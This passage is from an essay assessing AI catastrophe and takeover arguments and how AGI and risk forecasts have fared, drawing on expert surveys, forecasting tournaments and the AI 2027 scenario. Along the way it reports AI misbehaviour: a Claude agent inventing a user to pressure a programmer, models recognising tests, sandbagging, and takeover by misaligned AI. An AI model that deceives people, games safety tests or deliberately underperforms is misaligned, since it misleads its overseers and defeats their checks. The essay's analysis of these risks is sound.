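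Killing everyone would be extremely difficult. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and some have very little contact with the rest. A disease that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million survivors, who could isolate themselves. Wars also involve supply lines, bad weather and surprises, which intelligence alone can't overcome. These difficulties are a strong argument against expecting extinction by 2030.

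Some on the other side answer that a weaker player can't be expected to describe how a stronger one will win. A beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to name the winning moves. The comparison is imperfect because chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, while an AI would start with no army and know much less about its opponents. But it shows that the lack of a detailed account of how an AI would win is weak evidence of safety if the AI really is much more capable than its opponents.

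A better answer is that a catastrophe doesn't require everyone to die. The AI takeover Christiano warns of would be a catastrophe even if billions of people survived. An AI that people had at first allowed to run the economy and the armed forces might never need to fight a war. Marcus's argument about means is therefore much stronger against Coxon's warning than against Christiano's.

Marcus's argument about motive is harder to assess. The Claude agent that invented a user to put pressure on a programmer had a motive, but it was a local one that ended with the task. Carlsmith argues that longer tasks and more capable planners will turn such local motives into a general interest in power. Nobody has yet observed this on a large scale. It is fair for Marcus to ask for evidence and for his opponents to reply that the first clear evidence might come too late.

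He has also been milder about Coxon than his headline suggests. In another article, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he disagreed about timing and thought Coxon exaggerated, but found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the companies plausible. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, asks where insiders get their probabilities of extinction, since they have no framework for calculating them. The same question applies to very low estimates. An estimate of 0.01% is also a guess, because there are no past machine takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

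Other critics focus on the people giving the warnings, though bad motives wouldn't make the warnings false. LeCun says many of these people have an agenda. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says the worried young staff at AI companies are often naive and have never built real products. That description doesn't fit Hinton or Christiano. Marcus complains that every warning brings the companies more investment, but LeCun calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Christiano is asking the companies to stop some of their most valuable research, so he doesn't seem to be promoting them.

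### What have present models shown?

Evidence from current systems supports both sides. METR rated the catastrophic risk from automated research by Anthropic's July 2026 models as low, but suspected that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already reached what its policy calls dramatic acceleration. The company has said only that it "may imminently" do so. Under the policy, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment. Progress this fast, though not itself a catastrophe, shortens the time for which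 a low risk rating remains useful.

Misalignment is another source of danger besides automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that the company's models are unlikely to do great harm this way. Anthropic says the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, their known misalignment should do little harm, and they are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that is present in all situations. If they did have it, however, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence therefore rests much more on the models being well behaved than on its ability to stop a misaligned one.

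Outsiders have checked this part less thoroughly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

Behavioural tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having dangerous aims, and a model without such aims always passes its safety tests. If a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.5%. If it could recognize the tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 4.5%. Anthropic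 lists this problem among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models' abilities or tendencies will change suddenly as they grow.

A misaligned model might also do poor work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from sandbagging spread over many tasks, at least if the misalignment behind it was already known or appeared only in some situations. Sandbagging would still be a problem for companies that hope to use AI to make later AI safe, because they would need to know whether a disappointing result came from a flawed idea or from sandbagging.

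Current models have some of the traits that could make an AI dangerous, including deception in pursuit of a task and the ability to recognize some tests. Nobody has shown that they have lasting aims of their own or that they could hold on to power against organized resistance. This is a good reason to think a takeover by the models of 2026 is very unlikely, but it is less useful for judging the models of 2029, whose abilities nobody has tested.

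### Harm that needs no AGI

Marcus thinks machines lack a motive to cause harm, but a person using them can supply one. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others more than he fears AI itself, while Hinton worries about both.

Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI to help with cyberattacks, according to security analyses by AI companies that Bengio and colleagues cite. Biological weapons are more likely than cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe, because a virus spreads by itself. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, but this doesn't show that a novice could make such a weapon with a model's help.

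A small increase in attackers' chances of success can greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe. If ten groups a year tried to cause mass death and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the yearly risk would be about 1%. If AI advice raised each group's chance to one in a hundred, the yearly risk would be almost 10%, although 99 in 100 attempts would still fail. These figures are invented, and better defences could lower the risk again. But the example shows why a model doesn't have to be reliable or generally intelligent to be dangerous if misused.

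Tuning models to refuse dangerous requests, as LeCun proposes, helps only while users can't undo it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further and remove much of this tuning's effect. Some companies publish their weights, and Christiano's complaint about security suggests that others might have theirs stolen. So even if a company builds a model with no harmful aims and tests it honestly, someone else could still use it to plan an attack.

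## How have forecasts of general intelligence and catastrophe fared?

Nobody can test in advance when AGI will arrive or whether it will cause a catastrophe, so both sides rely on forecasts. Some of these are now old enough to check. Forecasters who expected slow progress on AI benchmarks have mostly been wrong, and some prominent people who expected AI to take over whole jobs quickly have been wrong too. The forecasts of catastrophe cannot be checked yet, so it is tempting to judge them by the forecaster's record on other questions.

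### Two surveys of experts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance by 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that, and put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

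Only 170 people replied, and their answers differed by group. On average, the 72 who had attended AGI conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, while the 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%.

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a much larger and less self-selected group. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

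AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and their answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it makes little sense for this date to be later than the one for tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, say that the later milestone also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts had told both groups to consider only what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. Perhaps the second group gave later dates because they had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgery. Sarma and colleagues add that even with a single definition, a question's framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

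Wording affected the answers about danger too. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). AI Impacts put more specific questions to two smaller groups of about 150 people each. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the median was again 5%. The other group got the same question limited to cases where people could not control the AI, and the median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Chance may explain part of the difference between groups this small, and a gap between 5% and 10% in such surveys means very little.

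### From 2027 to 2050 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful desk work better than the 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

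| Who answered, and when | What would have to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 170 experts, 2012–13 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
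| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The institute asked experts when AGI would arrive if it arrives this century, and that condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is. Under that condition, the median expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers those figures to 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

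The forecast in the last row comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This is a narrower achievement than the institute's AGI, because such a system could be bad at accounting, and a company could use it privately, whatever it cost.

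Forecasts can depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an even chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 when the definition required either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a less than 4% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

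Even so, definitions explain only part of the 2026 gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI must outperform top human experts at virtually every task, a stricter standard than the institute's in most respects. Yet the institute's median expert gives a broadly similar milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039. The institute's requirements that the system be affordable and that most of the panel agree might add a few years, but they can't explain so large a gap. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with the same background, employer and evidence can disagree sharply about dates.

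Timing explains part of the remaining difference. The institute polled its panel half a year before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and that assessment was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates. Other people changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, cites experts who were saying by 19 November that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

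The panel's shorter-range answers suggest that some of its members would have changed their forecasts too. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. GPT-6 Astra already succeeds half the time on tasks about a working week long. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it can complete tasks of about seven hours with 80% success.

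### The record of cautious forecasters

The best evidence about cautious forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

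| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen. Four such surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by chance. They are not four separate mistakes, though, because all four results depended on the same improvement in language models. The experts did better but were still too cautious.

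The same people expected too much progress in green technology, so they didn't underestimate every kind of change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the existing trend.

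Forecasters who know AI well have also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the answer would be below about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

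Her new guess may be too high. In November METR put GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, and at the current rate of doubling, the best model would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that her January forecast was off by a factor of two or three. Because the quantity doubles every few months, that is an error of less than six months.

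### The record of bold forecasters

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and American hospitals offered a record number of diagnostic radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had meant only image reading, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice was to stop training radiologists, and reading images is only part of their job.

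Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer with his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was not writing 90% of the industry's code, though Amodei said that autumn that it was doing so in much of Anthropic. By late 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code on many teams, so his forecast of what AI would do was about a year early. Those teams still employ engineers, however, so a reader who took the forecast as a warning about jobs would have been misled.

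The most detailed bold forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change predicted to take a year takes about 18 months. In July they revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

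Individual predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by the project's central model, but only 66% of the pace shown on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

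The project's forecast dates have also moved back and forth. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

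Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and the team has published its errors more openly than most. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, its August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the team now infers from METR's report. But that inference relies on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused, which outsiders can't properly check. Because one report moved the team's dates so far, those dates should carry wide margins of error.

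People who expect human-level AI soon have predicted benchmarks well over a single year. In the group of forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This is a better record on AI than the superforecasters' in the tournament, but these forecasters were predicting only one year ahead and had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models.

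### Marcus's predictions

Marcus makes more dated predictions than most sceptics of progress. In December 2022 he warned that the first death linked to a chatbot might come the following year, and in March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks confiding in one. In 2024, after Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of the next year or within two, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, but Musk never replied. In January 2025 Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that companies would hype AI agents endlessly while the agents remained unreliable.

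Other forecasts have held up poorly. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a year before GPT-4 came out. He could argue that he meant reliability, which remains a problem, but few readers of that essay would have expected the progress that followed. In August 2024 he wrote that the generative AI bubble might be about to collapse, but by October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

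Some of his successes are also little evidence that he understands AI better than his opponents, because they made the same predictions. *AI 2027* described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and it did not forecast AGI for that year either.

Marcus said in Dubai in December 2026 that his "number one" forecast was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Some executives say AGI is already here, so testing that forecast requires an agreed definition. His list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage comes closer to providing one, because the two men have bet on it through the end of 2027. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, which the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest AI can nearly do. Others, such as writing a book that deserves a Pulitzer Prize, look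 much further off.

### Estimates of catastrophe

The tournament also asked about catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people are left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
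| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe before 2030 was very unlikely. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by then 50 times as likely. The questions left out a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive, so they don't cover all the takeovers that Paul Christiano and others now warn about.

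Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants spent four months discussing these numbers, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Superforecasters doubted that an AI could manage the logistics of killing people in remote places, or that it would have much reason to devote resources to it. Those who were more worried answered that an AI might need to succeed only once.

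The institute could not score the answers until 2100, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Their estimates are reassuring only if skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to predicting the future, and the evidence for that is limited to short-range questions. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting answers, because they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

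Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other. A reader commenting on the tournament summary noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Only 13 people contributed to that forecast, and a takeover need not kill anyone, but the difference seems too large to be explained by wording alone.

### Does a poor record on capabilities matter?

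An estimate of the chance of catastrophe combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a judgement about what would happen next. The tournament's results so far test only the forecast. How much an error in that forecast matters depends on the period the estimate covers.

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive only moderately affect forecasts of extinction risk for the whole century. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, they put the risk of human extinction at 1%. So even if they were completely wrong to doubt AGI, correcting that mistake would leave their estimate low. AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. Most of the disagreement between the groups is therefore about what AGI would do, and mathematics test results provide no evidence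 about that.

The mistake could matter much more for the risk before 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by then. If their 0.01% risk of catastrophe came entirely from AGI, they were in effect assuming a 1% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived. A reader who accepts that 1% but thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 would get a risk of 0.3%, or 30 times the superforecasters' figure. This calculation is rough because it divides medians from separate questions. The result may also be too low, since an early AGI would leave people less time to prepare. The superforecasters' 0.01% estimate relied heavily on their expectation of slow progress and now deserves little weight, but their doubts about whether an AI could kill so many people remain untested.

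The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their long-term estimates of risk were all close to zero. This is only a weak reason not to dismiss either side over its record, because many of the settled questions were about subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on those shows little about how well a person understands AI.

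The same caution applies to people who expected fast progress. Someone who predicted benchmark scores correctly has shown a good sense of how quickly models improve, but may still be wrong about epidemics, wars or how governments react to a rogue system. The later steps of the argument depend on these.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk for the coming year at 10%, another puts it near zero, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a safe year, the observer should give the pessimist a 47% chance of being right and the optimist 53%. After three safe years, the figures would be about 42% and 58%. Three safe years would be stronger evidence against Christiano's warning of roughly even odds within that time, but he made it on the condition that companies keep going as fast as they can.

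The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists, and the experts gave this a 9% chance.
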